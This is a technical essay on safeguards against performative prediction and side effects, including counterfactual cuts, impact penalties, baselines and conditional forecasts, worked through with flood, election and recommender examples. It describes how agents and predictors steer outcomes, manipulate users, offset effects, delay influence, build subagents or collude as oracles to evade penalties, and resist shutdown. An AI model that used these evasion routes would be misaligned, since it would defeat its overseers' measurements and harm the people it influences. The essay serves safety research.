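Their simplest test is a small prediction problem. At each step, a predictor forecasts two random numbers that both average zero, so its best forecast is zero for each. But if it forecasts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. A forecast just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now, but lets the predictor forecast the first number perfectly at the next step.

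Ordinary training, which makes small corrections to reduce the current error, almost never produced this kind of steering. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many models side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. They changed nothing else, including the measure of success. With large populations and frequent replacement, the predictors often learned to steer.

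In a second test, an agent played a game against its own previous move. Defecting always earned half a point more than cooperating on the current step, but it lowered the next step's reward by a full point. An agent that maximized only its current reward would have defected every time. With selection, many agents learned to cooperate, even when selection took place after every step and used only that step's reward. Krueger and colleagues think this happened because an agent that was cooperating had probably also cooperated on the step before, so it was already receiving the extra point. Selection based only on immediate reward can therefore favor long-term influence.

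Even without selection, a simple reinforcement learning method that gave no weight to future rewards mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, although the researchers had to choose the starting conditions to get this result.

These results matter for any safeguard that relies on short-sighted training. *MONA* (2025) proposes training a reinforcement learning system to optimize each action only for its immediate reward and an overseer's approval. *MONA* proves that such a system has a control incentive on the state its action leads to, but not on later states, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner has a control incentive on all these states. The proof concerns the objective for a single action, so developers could bring back the incentive on later states if they trained many such systems and kept the ones with the best long-term results.

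Krueger and colleagues' own remedy was the context swapping mentioned earlier. In both tests, moving the learners between copies of the environment at every step reduced the unwanted behavior to nearly the level seen without selection. The main exception was a population of ten learners with selection after every step, where up to 20% of moves were still cooperative.

### Recommenders that change their users

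Krueger and colleagues also built a simulated news site with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. At each step, a user visits, the recommender chooses an article for the top position, and the user clicks on an article. The user's type then becomes more or less likely to return, depending on its interest in the top article. Its interest in that kind of article also grows, a rule based on psychologists' finding that people are more likely to believe a story they have seen before.

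The researchers trained 20 recommenders at a time to predict clicks, with and without selection every 10 steps, and repeated the experiment 20 times. Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made users' interests change faster and further, and the mix of users change faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left.

At the same level of accuracy, selection led to larger changes in users when accuracy was above 60% and smaller changes when it was below. A safety test on a weak recommender could therefore miss an incentive that a stronger one would exploit.

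Context swapping failed here. All the copies of the site started with the same users, but the copies diverged over time, so what worked on one could be wrong for the next. The recommenders also returned to sites they had already changed, so they kept some of the incentive to change them.

Farquhar and colleagues then tested path-specific objectives in the same simulation, over 2,000 steps and with 100 random seeds. They treated users' interests as delicate but not users' loyalty, because a recommender can fairly earn loyalty by giving good service. When the program selected the best recommenders, it scored each one as if users' interests had not responded to its recommendations. They tried a version of each replacement described earlier: users' starting interests, the interests users would have developed under random recommendations, and a rule in which each user's favorite topic becomes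 slightly more popular at every step.

All three slowed the drift in users' interests by similar amounts, with the random-recommendation baseline doing slightly better than the others. None meaningfully reduced accuracy or noticeably changed the drift in loyalty, and each added less than 15% to training time. Context swapping seemed to work at first because it slowed learning. Later it made the recommenders more accurate, and users' interests ended up drifting more.

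But users' interests still drifted under the path-specific objectives, as they did under random recommendations. In this simulation, people become more interested in whatever they see, and an accurate recommender keeps showing them their favorite topics, so accuracy alone speeds up the drift. The researchers built that effect into the simulation, so the results don't measure how strongly real readers would react. They do show that a cut can work as designed while the variable it protects keeps changing.

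It is harder to say whether the remaining drift was harmful. Farquhar and colleagues could calculate a corrected score for the ice cream agent, because everyone agrees that pushing people into rivers is bad, but not for the recommenders, because they didn't know how users' preferences should develop.

### Penalties that resist other people's changes

An influence penalty can go wrong in the opposite way. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) warned that an agent penalized for any change to its environment would also resist changes caused by natural processes and other agents. Researchers call this clinginess.

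Krakovna and colleagues used a simulated sushi restaurant to test whether a penalty can lead an agent to interfere with events it didn't cause. A dish moves along a conveyor belt toward a hungry customer, who will eat it at the end. The agent only has to reach a goal square, and it can get there just as quickly whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. Without a penalty, it usually left the dish alone. With a penalty for moving away from the starting state, measured by relative reachability or attainable utility, it took the dish. Eating the dish can't be undone, so the penalty gave the agent a reason to prevent it.

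This happened because the baseline left out changes that would have occurred without the agent. Comparing against what would happen if the agent did nothing fixes the problem, since the customer eats the sushi in that case too.

Permanent inaction, however, has its own fault. In another test, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. If the agent had never acted, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a change. Under many of the penalties, the agent saved the vase, collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. The stepwise baseline prevents this. These are the results for relative reachability when states that take longer to reach count for less:

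| Baseline | Sushi test | Vase test |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes the customer's food | Saves the vase |
| Permanent inaction | Leaves the food alone | Saves the vase, then puts it back to break |
| Stepwise inaction | Leaves the food alone | Saves the vase |

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that people sometimes want an agent to undo its own effects, which the stepwise baseline doesn't encourage. For example, an agent that opens the front door to go shopping should close it so that the wind doesn't knock over a vase inside. With the stepwise baseline, the agent receives the whole penalty when it opens the door and gains nothing by closing it. Lindner and colleagues found no existing baseline that encouraged an agent to undo such harmful effects without also encouraging it to undo its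 useful work.

Even a perfect baseline doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. Lindner and colleagues imagine a system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the total mass of the plant's waste. It might choose a process that produces a small amount of toxic waste over one that produces a larger amount of harmless oxygen. Forecasts raise the same problem. Krueger and colleagues mention a system that warns drivers of imminent collisions. Its warnings are meant to prevent the crashes they predict, but a penalty on influence would count every prevented crash against the system.

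### Forecasting an election

Election forecasts can show both faults. Suppose a predictor forecasts a candidate's lead in next week's poll, and some voters like to back a winner. If the lead would otherwise stay at L points, publishing a forecast of p points makes it L + 0.05p.

With the cut, the predictor's best forecast each week is L, the lead if nobody reads that week's forecast, so it has no reason to help either candidate. But each forecast still increases the lead by 5%, so a lead of 4 points grows to about 10.6 after 20 weeks. Voters' support is unstable here because these small effects compound, even though the predictor has no motive to cause them. The cut treats this case the same as one where voters prefer underdogs and each forecast shrinks the lead by 5%, in which case the lead would fall to about 1.4 points.

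With a penalty, the result depends on the baseline. Suppose a scandal cut the candidate's lead from 4 points to 1. If the baseline is the original 4-point lead and the penalty weight is 100 per point, the predictor's best forecast under squared loss is a lead of 3.8 points, although the next poll will show 1.2. The predictor exaggerates the lead to counteract a change that voters made themselves, much as the agent in the restaurant took the customer's food.

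If the baseline is instead the lead without that week's forecast, the scandal no longer counts as influence. The predictor's best forecast is then 0, the only forecast that moves no voters. The penalty no longer works against the voters' decision, but it leads the predictor to call the race a tie when one candidate is ahead by a point.

A baseline of permanent inaction could produce a stranger forecast. Suppose earlier forecasts have raised the lead from 4 points to 6. With a weight of 300, the predictor would do best to forecast that the other candidate is ahead by 2, to undo some of its past influence. With the stepwise baseline and the same weight, it would forecast a tie.

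Carey's advice is hard to apply here. The cut is a good choice if support is stable, but this example assumes it isn't. A penalty is a good choice if designers know how support ought to develop, but in a democracy they shouldn't be deciding that. With the no-forecast baseline, designers don't have to choose a winner, but a voter who learned something useful from the forecast is still treated the same as one who just followed the crowd.

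### Forecasting a price

Prices can be more stable than votes in one respect. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that systems that already withstand competitive pressure may be stable. A market with many independent traders might therefore move little in response to one more forecast, though this is less likely if most traders follow the same forecast.

Suppose a share trades at $100 and would fall to $95 over the next month if nobody read a forecast. With the cut, the predictor forecasts $95. Traders read the forecast and sell, and the price falls to $95 that afternoon. Many economists would say the market is working properly, because the price now reflects better information. But if some traders had bought with borrowed money, the fall might force them to sell too, and the price could drop to $85. The predictor had no incentive to cause either fall, and the cut doesn't discourage either one.

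A penalty would discourage both, but the second more strongly. It would also face a problem that Lindner and colleagues describe for environments highly sensitive to small disturbances. Almost any action in such environments makes the future differ from the baseline, so a large penalty weight leads the agent to do nothing, while a small one may fail to prevent real harm.

Suppose that publishing any forecast changes the order in which people trade, so that the closing price becomes effectively independent of what it would have been without the forecast. In both cases, the price follows the same bell curve, with a standard deviation of $2. If the penalty compares the actual closing price with the price without the forecast, the two differ by about $2.26 on average, even though the forecast pushed the price in no particular direction. A forecast that also raised the average price by $1 would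 have a measured influence of about $2.40, so the penalty would barely distinguish manipulation from noise.

Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing probabilities instead, an idea they credit to Armstrong and Levinstein. The harmless forecast would then have no measured influence, because it leaves the range of likely prices unchanged. The manipulative one would be easy to detect. In 2021 they knew of no impact penalty that worked this way. This measure would still penalize the predictor for the honest forecast that moved the share price to $95 one month early.

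## What each remedy costs in accuracy and usefulness

People usually consult a forecast so they can act on it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) illustrates this with two hospital models. A readmission model predicts which patients will soon be back in hospital, and a high score triggers follow-up care that may keep them out, proving the forecast wrong. A mortality model predicts which patients will die, and a high score may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, so the model looks accurate partly because of deaths it helped to cause. An influence penalty counts against both models, even though the readmission model is useful because of its influence.

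### A flood warning

Suppose a river may flood a town tonight. A house has a 0.6 chance of damage if its owner does nothing and a 0.1 chance if the owner puts out sandbags. Without a warning, nobody puts out sandbags. If owners read a report that the chance of damage is p, a share p of them put out sandbags, so the average chance of damage is 0.6(1 − p) + 0.1p, or 0.6 − 0.5p.

With the counterfactual cut, the predictor reports a 0.6 chance of damage, but the chance falls to 0.3 after people read the report. Only a report of 0.4 would still be accurate after people read it, since 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4.

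With ordinary squared loss, the expected loss is 0.6 − 1.7p + 2p², which is lowest at p = 0.425, so steering exaggerates the forecast only slightly here. Penalizing the squared influence, measured against the case where nobody reads a warning, adds λ(0.5p)² to the expected loss and changes the best report to 1.7/(4 + 0.5λ).

| Scoring | Best report | Chance of damage once people read it | Error in the report |
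|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss (λ = 0) | 0.425 | 0.388 | 0.04 too high |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 0.378 | 0.411 | 0.03 too low |
| Penalty, λ = 10 | 0.189 | 0.506 | 0.32 too low |
| Penalty, λ = 100 | 0.031 | 0.584 | 0.55 too low |
| Counterfactual cut | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 too high |

As the weight grows, the best report tends to 0. The predictor ends up reporting no danger on a night when the chance of damage is almost 0.6, because that report changes nobody's plans. With a penalty on the absolute size of the influence, this happens at any weight of 3.4 or more.

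In a town of 1,000 houses, a weight of 10 means about 506 damaged houses, compared with 400 after the accurate report.

The cut leads to the least damage in the table, but low damage alone doesn't make 0.6 a good forecast. A report of 1 would lower the chance of damage to 0.1, so it would be badly wrong.

The 0.6 forecast tells an owner deciding whether to use sandbags the risk of doing nothing, but an insurer needs to know how many houses the flood will actually damage. If each damaged house costs $10,000, an insurer who treats 0.6 as the expected damage rate will set aside $6 million for the town and pay out about $3 million. Owners may also notice over the years that damage occurs only about half as often as the 0.6 warnings predict, and start to ignore them.

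### Choosing the penalty weight

In this example, a squared penalty with a weight of 0.5 happens to make the accurate report of 0.4 the best one. A designer has no obvious way to find that weight in advance.

The penalty's weight is hard to set partly because, as Lindner and colleagues note, it generally has to convert the measure of impact into the units of the main objective. If the designer measures influence in percentage points instead of probabilities, an influence of 0.2 becomes 20 and its square rises from 0.04 to 400, so the weight must be 10,000 times smaller to have the same effect.

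Rescaling the penalty can help. In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), Turner and colleagues divided their penalty by the agent's total ability to achieve its extra goals. Reaching the main goal ended the episode, and with it any chance of achieving the extra ones, so an agent got 1 − λ for finishing its task, where λ is the penalty's weight. When λ was above 1, the agent never finished. This limit was the same across different test environments, but the designers still had to decide how far below it to set λ.

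Designers could instead cap influence. In the flood example, the predictor would prefer to report 0.425, but a cap of 0.2 makes 0.4 its best report. A town council can understand and debate "no warning may change the chance of damage by more than 0.2" more easily than "λ = 0.5". Ramirez and colleagues argue that this matters for accountability. Raising a cap visibly changes a stated rule, while lowering a penalty weight looks like routine tuning even though it also relaxes a requirement.

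Caps can also be easier to meet. In one of their experiments, a classifier had to give one of two classes an average predicted probability of at least 70%. None of the fixed weights they tried produced 70%, but a method that adjusted the weight during training did so across a wide range of settings.

But a cap that suits one night can be dangerous on another. Suppose the river is higher, and the chance of damage is 0.9 − 0.5p. The accurate report is now 0.6, which lowers the chance of damage by 0.3. The cap of 0.2 still holds the report at 0.4, although the real chance of damage after that report is 0.7. The fixed weight of 0.5 gives a more accurate report of 0.54, after which the real chance is 0.63.

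Designers often try different penalty weights until the system behaves acceptably. Turner and colleagues suggest starting high and working down, which reduces the risk of deploying an agent that isn't cautious enough. In one of their environments, side effects came back when the weight was small. Starting at zero and working up would expose people to steering during the search.

Starting with a high penalty weight is safe only if it is safe for the system to do too little. That may be true of a robot that stands still, but it is not true of a flood service that publishes a probability of 0.03. Lindner and colleagues add that the range of useful weights can be very narrow, so a search with fixed steps may jump straight from a system that does nothing to one that does harm.

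A weight that works for one question may also fail on another. Ramirez and colleagues explain that a weight's effect depends on the scale and shape of the functions it balances. The squared weight of 0.5 that gives an accurate flood warning would make the newspaper report a 0.014 chance of a bank run when the honest report is 0.3. A weight of 10 raises the newspaper's report to 0.256 but cuts the flood warning to less than half its accurate value.

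A shared cap fails here too. The accurate flood warning changes the chance of damage by 0.2, while the newspaper's false report of 0 changes the chance of a run by only 0.12. Any cap loose enough to allow the more useful flood warning also allows the false reassurance.

### The choice hidden in the cut

The cut has no penalty weight, but someone still has to decide what "no influence" means. With the path-specific objectives of Farquhar and colleagues, the choice of default action alone can change the flood forecast a great deal:

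| What happens under the default | Best report with the cut | Chance of damage once people read it |
|---|---|---|
| There is no bulletin, and nobody acts | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| There is no bulletin, and half the owners put out sandbags just in case | 0.35 | 0.425 |
| The bulletin gives the long-run frequency of damage, 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| The bulletin says 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The second row could well happen in a town that expects a bulletin every night. Armstrong and Levinstein noticed a similar problem with their baseline, a world in which nobody managed to turn the AI on. People in that world would probably doubt their earlier estimates and try to turn it on again, so their behavior would not show what life without the AI was like.

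In the last row, the cut gives an accurate forecast, but only because the designer chose a default that was already accurate. A designer could find that default by using each report as the next default. The reports would be 0.6, 0.3, 0.45, 0.375 and so on, approaching 0.4, as long as the river and the owners' reactions stayed the same.

Even when nobody reads a forecast, people still act in ways that affect the outcome. Zezulka and Genin, in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* (2025), discuss a case based on a study in Pittsburgh. A model gave pneumonia patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of death than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals admitted them directly to intensive care. If doctors used the model to decide whom to send home, they would send home patients like those who had survived because of that care.

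Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of these patients die with intensive care and 15% die without it, and that doctors will admit anyone whose reported risk is at least 10%. If nobody reads the forecast, the doctors provide intensive care as usual and 2% die. With the cut, the predictor therefore reports 2%, the doctors send the patients home, and 15% die. A penalty would do better here because it would favor a report of 10%, which is false but keeps the patients in intensive care and leaves their risk at 2%. The ordinary squared loss also favors 10%, because survival is more predictable when the patients get intensive care.

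### Forecasting what each response would lead to

Zezulka and Genin trace the pneumonia problem to an ambiguity. "This patient is low risk" could mean low risk whatever the doctors do, or low risk if they treat the patient as usual. A standard statistical forecast has the second meaning, but a doctor deciding on treatment is likely to take it in the first sense.

Zezulka and Genin write the outcome as Y = Y¹D + Y⁰(1 − D), where D is 1 if the doctors intervene and 0 if they don't, Y¹ is the outcome with the intervention, and Y⁰ is the outcome without it. A standard forecast of Y mixes the two and includes a guess about what the doctors will do. Zezulka and Genin want forecasts of both Y⁰ and Y¹, judged largely on their accuracy. For the flood, these would be a 0.6 chance of damage without sandbags and a 0.1 chance with them.

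By this standard, a self-fulfilling forecast isn't good enough. A modeler who wants a forecast about the asthma patients to be accurate after publication might have to report a middling risk and hope that confused doctors produce middling results. In the flood example, the report of 0.4 is accurate but leaves most owners without sandbags, and none of them learn from it how much sandbags would help.

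Zezulka and Genin also reject steering people toward good outcomes. They imagine modelers who adjust the risk scores of unemployed women so that caseworkers will give the women places in job training. At first this narrows the gender gap in employment. Then the caseworkers notice the shift, stop trusting the scores and begin giving the places to other people.

Forecasts of both outcomes can also help people who disagree about goals. In the same example, some policymakers want to train the people with the worst prospects, while others worry about wasting places on people who won't benefit. In earlier work on Swiss data, Zezulka and Genin found that training tended to help high-risk workers more, so both groups could support giving them places. A single risk score for each worker would not have shown this.

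The argument assumes that a forecast affects which action people choose but not what the action does. Zezulka and Genin say this could fail in a hospital if doctors become complacent after hearing that a patient will do well, or if a patient overhears an alarming forecast and responds less well to treatment. They think careful communication can usually prevent this when the people who choose the treatment don't also provide the care.

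Public forecasts are harder. If sandbags around some houses push water toward others, a warning that persuades more owners to act will raise the risk for those who don't. The forecast of 0.6 for an unprotected house then becomes performative again, so the owners would need a forecast for each possible number of protected houses.

Boeken and colleagues make this condition precise. A forecast for each response is certain to have a correct answer if the forecast can affect the outcome only through that response, and nothing else causes both the response and the outcome. If you know only the causal diagram, you can be certain of this only if every other connection between the forecast and the outcome is blocked. In their epidemic example, where every single-number forecast turned out wrong, the pair "many cases without social distancing, few cases with it" is correct.

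The list of responses also has to be detailed enough. Hudson imagines a professor who asks for predictions about lunch at several restaurants but doesn't specify the dish. The predictor could lead the professor to order something cheap by predicting a disappointing meal. Adding more detail leaves less room for influence, but it can produce an enormous number of options. Hudson shows that a decision-maker can search them efficiently by repeatedly splitting them into two groups and asking for predictions about each.

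### Keeping conditional forecasts honest

Even with a well-chosen list, the predictor can gain by influencing which response people choose, as in the earlier example with two actions. Suppose sandbags cost an owner 60% as much as flood damage, and the honest forecasts are a 0.6 chance of damage without sandbags and a 0.1 chance with them. In units of the damage, the expected cost is 0.6 for doing nothing and 0.7 for using sandbags. The owner does nothing, and the predictor's expected squared loss is 0.24.

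If the predictor instead reports a 0.8 chance of damage without sandbags, the owner puts them out. The predictor's honest forecast of 0.1 for a protected house then has an expected loss of only 0.09. The owner has wasted money, and the false 0.8 can't be tested because the house had sandbags.

One of the two remedies Boeken and colleagues offer is to reward the predictor for how well things turn out for the owner, plus a small bonus for accuracy. Doing nothing is better for this owner by 0.1, so if the largest possible bonus is below 0.1, the predictor can't gain by misleading the owner. But the designer has to know what the owner wants and roughly how much better the best option is, so neighbors with different costs would need different scores.

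Their other remedy is to score only the forecast's error. Suppose n owners choose the same response after a forecast of f, and a share r of their houses suffer damage. The score is

(r − f)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1).

The subtracted term corrects for chance variation in r, so on average the score equals the square of the forecast's true error. The predictor therefore gains nothing by steering people toward a case that is easier to predict. If the town publishes a single report, an accurate report of 0.4 scores best. But the correction assumes that cases are independent, and a flood tends to damage neighboring houses together. The score also gives the predictor no reason to be honest about a response that nobody chooses.

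In Hudson's competition between predictors, each predictor's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others, so the scores add up to zero. If the owner puts out sandbags, the outcome becomes easier for all of them to predict, so none gains an advantage.

Hudson combines this with a rule that the owner goes by the most favorable forecast for each option. If one predictor exaggerates the risk of doing nothing to 0.8 and another honestly reports 0.6, the owner uses the 0.6 and does nothing. The exaggerated forecast then has an expected loss of 0.28 and the honest one 0.24, so the honest predictor wins. Hudson proves that if the predictors reach an equilibrium, the owner always chooses the option they would prefer if they knew the true chances. He also proves that without this kind of competition, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes and actions alike can achieve the same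 result.

He tested the idea in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, deliberately using a training method that let predictors learn from their effect on the decision-maker's choice. Without competition, they became very accurate about the chosen action but less accurate about the actions overall, and the decision-maker's results soon stopped improving. Overall accuracy and the decision-maker's results both kept improving when predictors competed. Competition also reduced manipulation by predictors that had already learned to manipulate.

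Hudson's proofs assume that every predictor has the true probabilities. Suppose one predictor has no information about floods and always answers 0.5, for an expected loss of 0.25. A better-informed rival beats it by 0.01 if the owner does nothing and by 0.16 if the owner uses sandbags. If the rival can influence the decision, it again has an incentive to steer the owner toward sandbags.

### Reporting a range

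Providing a forecast for each response is hard when thousands of people will respond in different ways. Heitzig proposes a set-valued oracle that follows a fixed rule instead of choosing among self-fulfilling answers. It needs only an estimate of the overall reaction to each possible answer, not a list of responses.

For the flood, the calculation starts with the chance of damage when the predictor gives no answer, which is 0.6. Telling people 0.6 lowers the chance to 0.3, telling them 0.3 raises it to 0.45, and every later value falls between 0.3 and 0.45. If owners who read a range react to its midpoint, Heitzig's method reports the range from 0.3 to 0.6. If all the owners then act on the same number or narrower range within it, the chance of damage will still lie inside the reported range.

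The range includes the accurate forecast of 0.4, but it is wide and contains some values that could never come true. The chance would be between 0.3 and 0.45 however people read the range, and 0.6 if the predictor gave no answer. The range includes 0.5 only because the method fills the gap between 0.45 and 0.6. The insurer would learn that claims should come to between $3 million and $6 million. A council that evacuates the town whenever the risk is above 0.5 would need another rule, because the range extends to both sides of 0.5. Heitzig suggests using the top of a range for safety checks, which here would mean evacuating.

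Ranges can be even less informative when several forecasts would fulfill themselves. In Heitzig's startup example, forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each be correct if announced, and the chance of success with no announcement is 0.4. The smallest set that meets his conditions runs from 0.10 to about 0.26, with a few isolated values up to 0.4. It leaves out 0.8 and 0.9 because repeatedly updating the forecast from 0.4 leads down to 0.1. A variant that includes every self-fulfilling forecast runs from 0.10 to 0.90.

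The founder would therefore get either a discouraging answer that leaves out two ways her company could succeed, or an answer that rules out almost nothing. Heitzig describes the choice between these versions as a real modeling decision, and the oracle's designer has to make it.

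## Hiding influence or routing it around the safeguard

An influence penalty applies only to the influence that the designer measures, and it leaves the predictor's original incentive to steer in place. Unmeasured influence still improves the score without being penalized, so a capable predictor can gain by shifting its influence to other variables, later dates or other systems.

The counterfactual cut gives the predictor no reason to hide its influence along the path the designer severed, because influence along that path does not affect its score. But its influence can still affect the score through a path the designer left out of the model.

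A forecast can also have an unmeasured effect that doesn't improve the predictor's score. This leakage can do harm, but the predictor has no incentive to cause or increase it.

### Influence that arrives after the measurement

Suppose the newspaper's predictor now makes two forecasts. Depositors read the one for this week, while the one for next week stays sealed until that week is over. The predictor's loss is the sum of the two squared losses. Depositors remember this week's report, so a report of p makes the chance of a run 0.18 + 0.4p in both weeks. The designer sets an absolute penalty with a weight of 0.5, which was enough to stop the steering when there was only one week. If the sealed forecast is honest, the expected totals are:

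| What the penalty covers | Total loss for a report of 0 | Total loss for a report of 0.3 | Best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| This week's influence | 0.388 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Both weeks' influence | 0.448 | 0.42 | 0.3 |

The penalty also changes which kind of influence benefits the predictor most. If one wording of a report calms depositors this week and another calms them just as much next week, the second wording improves the score equally and avoids the penalty.

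Researchers who study side effects call this the problem of delayed effects. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt, where it will break a few steps later. Right after the action, the vase is still intact, as it would have been if the agent had done nothing, so comparison with the stepwise baseline shows no change. When the vase later breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing on its latest step, so the agent is never penalized for it.

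The usual fix is a rollout, which simulates the future after the action and after inaction, then compares the two. Turner and colleagues compared them at one later moment, which misses anything that happens after it. Krakovna and colleagues compared them at every later step and gave step k a weight of (1 − γ)γᵏ, where γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. If γ is 0.95, a permanent change that begins 50 steps from now counts about 8% as much as one that begins immediately. Delaying a change is therefore an advantage when the penalty discounts the future faster than the score does. If both discount at the same rate, delay gives no advantage, because the gain shrinks as fast as the penalty.

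Rollouts usually assume that the agent does nothing after its current action. Lindner and colleagues object that a simulated agent could then jump without preparing to land. Similarly, a newspaper might publish a rough forecast on Monday and plan to correct it on Tuesday. The rollout would leave out the correction, so the newspaper would be penalized for a panic that the correction would prevent. Lindner and colleagues suggest simulating the agent's actual policy instead.

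### Cancelling the effect afterwards

Offsetting means undoing an effect to reduce the penalty, as the agent did when it put the saved vase back on the belt. It can also hide influence. Suppose a forecast changes withdrawals by 0.1 units in each of ten weeks, and the designer sets a weekly penalty of 1 per unit of difference from the permanent-inaction baseline, for a total of 1. If the predictor receives its score after the first week and then publishes an opposite forecast, the total penalty falls to 0.1. A designer who checks withdrawals only in the tenth week will find no influence, although some people may have lost money in the first.

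The stepwise baseline removes this incentive, but also any reason to undo a harmful effect, such as leaving the front door open.

Lindner and colleagues examine another repair from Krakovna's later work, which keeps the permanent-inaction baseline but rewards the agent for as long as its task stays done. An agent that put the vase back would then lose its reward. They find three problems:

- The reward may be large enough that the agent pursues the finished state despite its side effects.
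- Many tasks have no finished state. A forecaster, for example, collects a score on one forecast after another.
- An agent that keeps earning after it finishes has a reason to prevent people from shutting it down.

They suggest using a causal diagram to separate the consequences of reaching the goal from everything else. The agent would have to leave those consequences alone but could undo its other effects. They say extending this to tasks without a goal state is an open problem. Forecasting adds a difficulty, because wanted and unwanted effects can both come from people reading the forecast. For example, a flood warning leads some people to put out sandbags and others to panic-buy.

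### Getting another system to do it

A penalty on one agent's power may not cover a second agent that the first one builds. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (Armstrong, 2020) works through this problem for attainable utility preservation, which penalizes changes in what an agent could achieve.

In his example, a robot earns a reward when any robot reaches a blue button. The designers measure the first robot's power by how quickly it could reach a red button, which is 8 moves away at the start. The short route to the blue button takes 9 moves but passes close to the red button, so a heavy penalty makes the robot take a 28-move route instead.

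But the robot also has the parts to build a helper, which Armstrong calls a subagent. The helper can take the short route while the first robot stays eight moves from the red button, so the first robot's measured power doesn't change. Building the helper yields more reward than the long route if construction takes fewer than 19 turns. If rewards lose 5% of their value each turn, the long route yields 0.24, while a helper that takes five turns to build yields 0.49.

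For this to work, the first robot has to give up some control. If it could order the helper to the red button, the helper's position would count toward its own power.

The stepwise baseline is easier to defeat, because an agent that does nothing is never penalized. The robot builds a helper that waits two turns before it moves, so the helper can't affect how quickly the robot could reach the red button. From then on, the robot does nothing and incurs no penalty, whatever the helper does. In an earlier post, *Appendix*, Armstrong describes a corridor lined with squares that let a robot teleport anywhere. The robot subject to the penalty zigzags down the corridor to stay exactly two moves from the nearest square, while its helper walks straight onto a square.

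Rollouts don't reliably stop the robot from evading the penalty. The robot can program its helper to preserve the robot's measured power whenever the robot follows the policy assumed in the simulation, and to act without restriction otherwise. The simulation then shows no change in power, but in reality the robot departs from that policy by standing still, which leaves the helper unrestricted. *(In)action rollouts* examines a stricter form of the penalty and finds that the helper has nearly the same freedom once it knows that the robot isn't following the simulated policy. If the simulated policy is to do nothing, the helper can't tell the simulation from reality, and the penalty works like one with a permanent-inaction baseline.

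That baseline holds up better, according to Armstrong's analysis:

| What the penalty targets | Stepwise baseline | Permanent-inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Gains in the agent's power | The helper defeats it | The helper mostly defeats it |
| Losses of the agent's power | The helper defeats it | It still works |

With permanent inaction as the baseline, relative reachability is harder to evade through a helper than attainable utility preservation is, because it penalizes only losses. But that baseline also encourages offsetting, and a designer who switches to the stepwise baseline to prevent offsetting makes helpers more useful for evading the penalty.

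To fix this by counting the helper's power as well, the designer would have to define "helper". Armstrong points out that the robot could get a similar result by rolling a boulder toward the blue button, and it makes little sense to ask what the boulder could achieve if it chose another goal.

Another proposal adds a goal that is satisfied in every state except the one before the helper exists, so that creating the helper counts as a change. Armstrong, in a comment on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, replied that this still requires a general definition of a helper, which he suspects is impossible. The counterargument is that designers only need to recognize the starting state. Armstrong also objected that the penalty for building the helper must exceed the penalties the agent would incur without one.

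Helpers are one case of a more general problem. These penalties depend on what the agent could do in the future, so it can reduce them by restricting its future actions. A robot that made itself unable to turn could walk right past the red button without gaining any measured power to reach it. A reply to *Appendix* called this mismatch between measured and actual power the main open challenge in impact measurement.

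A predictor can't assemble a robot, so its forecasts would have to lead someone else to act. For example, an alarming forecast might prompt a trading firm to launch its own automated bulletin. Depositors would react to the bulletin, but the newspaper's readership, and so its measured power, would stay the same. Armstrong's examples show that such loopholes exist in worlds he designed by hand, but not how easily a trained forecaster would find one.

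Limiting what a predictor can publish leaves it less room to recruit anyone. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a "low-bandwidth" oracle, which chooses from a short list of answers that people consider safe. It can still steer the outcome, because it is scored on answers that people read. Two such oracles could also collude. Suppose people consider any message of up to 5 bits safe, but ask two oracles for half of a 10-bit answer each. If nobody can check the first half until the second arrives, the oracles can each supply half of a dangerous message that gets them both released. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend scoring and shutting down the first oracle before starting the second.

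### When a player's skill stands in for an opinion

In 2021, Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman argued that the safeguard can fail even when the designer cuts the intended path of influence. Their example is an algorithm that chooses opponents for new players of a mobile game to maximize what the players spend. It can match a beginner with a stronger opponent who carries an expensive weapon. The beginner loses, concludes that the weapon made the difference, and buys it.

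To stop the algorithm from manipulating players' opinions of the weapons, the designer makes the cut by predicting each player's spending as if the player still ranked the weapons as they did before the match.

The cut works when the choice is between a longsword and a flashier, more expensive sword that is no better. Players learn to use a sword whichever opponent they meet. With their original rankings restored, the algorithm predicts that they will buy the cheaper sword in both cases, so it gains nothing by showing them the expensive one.

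Armstrong and Gorman then replace the expensive sword with an equally flashy mace. A player who loses to a mace comes to overrate maces but also starts learning how to use one. Say the longsword costs $5 and the mace $20:

| Opponent's weapon | What the player learns to use | Player's opinion | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Sword | The weapons are equally good | $5 |
| Mace | Mace | The mace is better | $20 |
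| Mace, with the original opinion restored | Mace | The weapons are equally good | Never observed |

The cut requires the last row, but skill and opinion always change together in the data. Suppose the algorithm predicts spending as 5 + br + ck, where r is 1 if the player prefers the mace and k is 1 if the player has learned to use it. The data show that b + c = 15, but not the values of b and c individually.

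Restoring the original opinion sets r to 0, so the predicted gain from showing the mace is c. If the algorithm attributes all the extra spending to opinion, c is 0 and the cut removes the incentive. If it attributes all the spending to skill, c is 15 and the cut changes nothing. If it divides the credit equally, the cut removes only half the incentive.

A larger dataset may include a few players who learn to use the mace without changing their opinion of it, but those players can be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who ignores the weapons' power and buys the mace for its looks. The algorithm could end up choosing everyone's opponents based on what that artist did.

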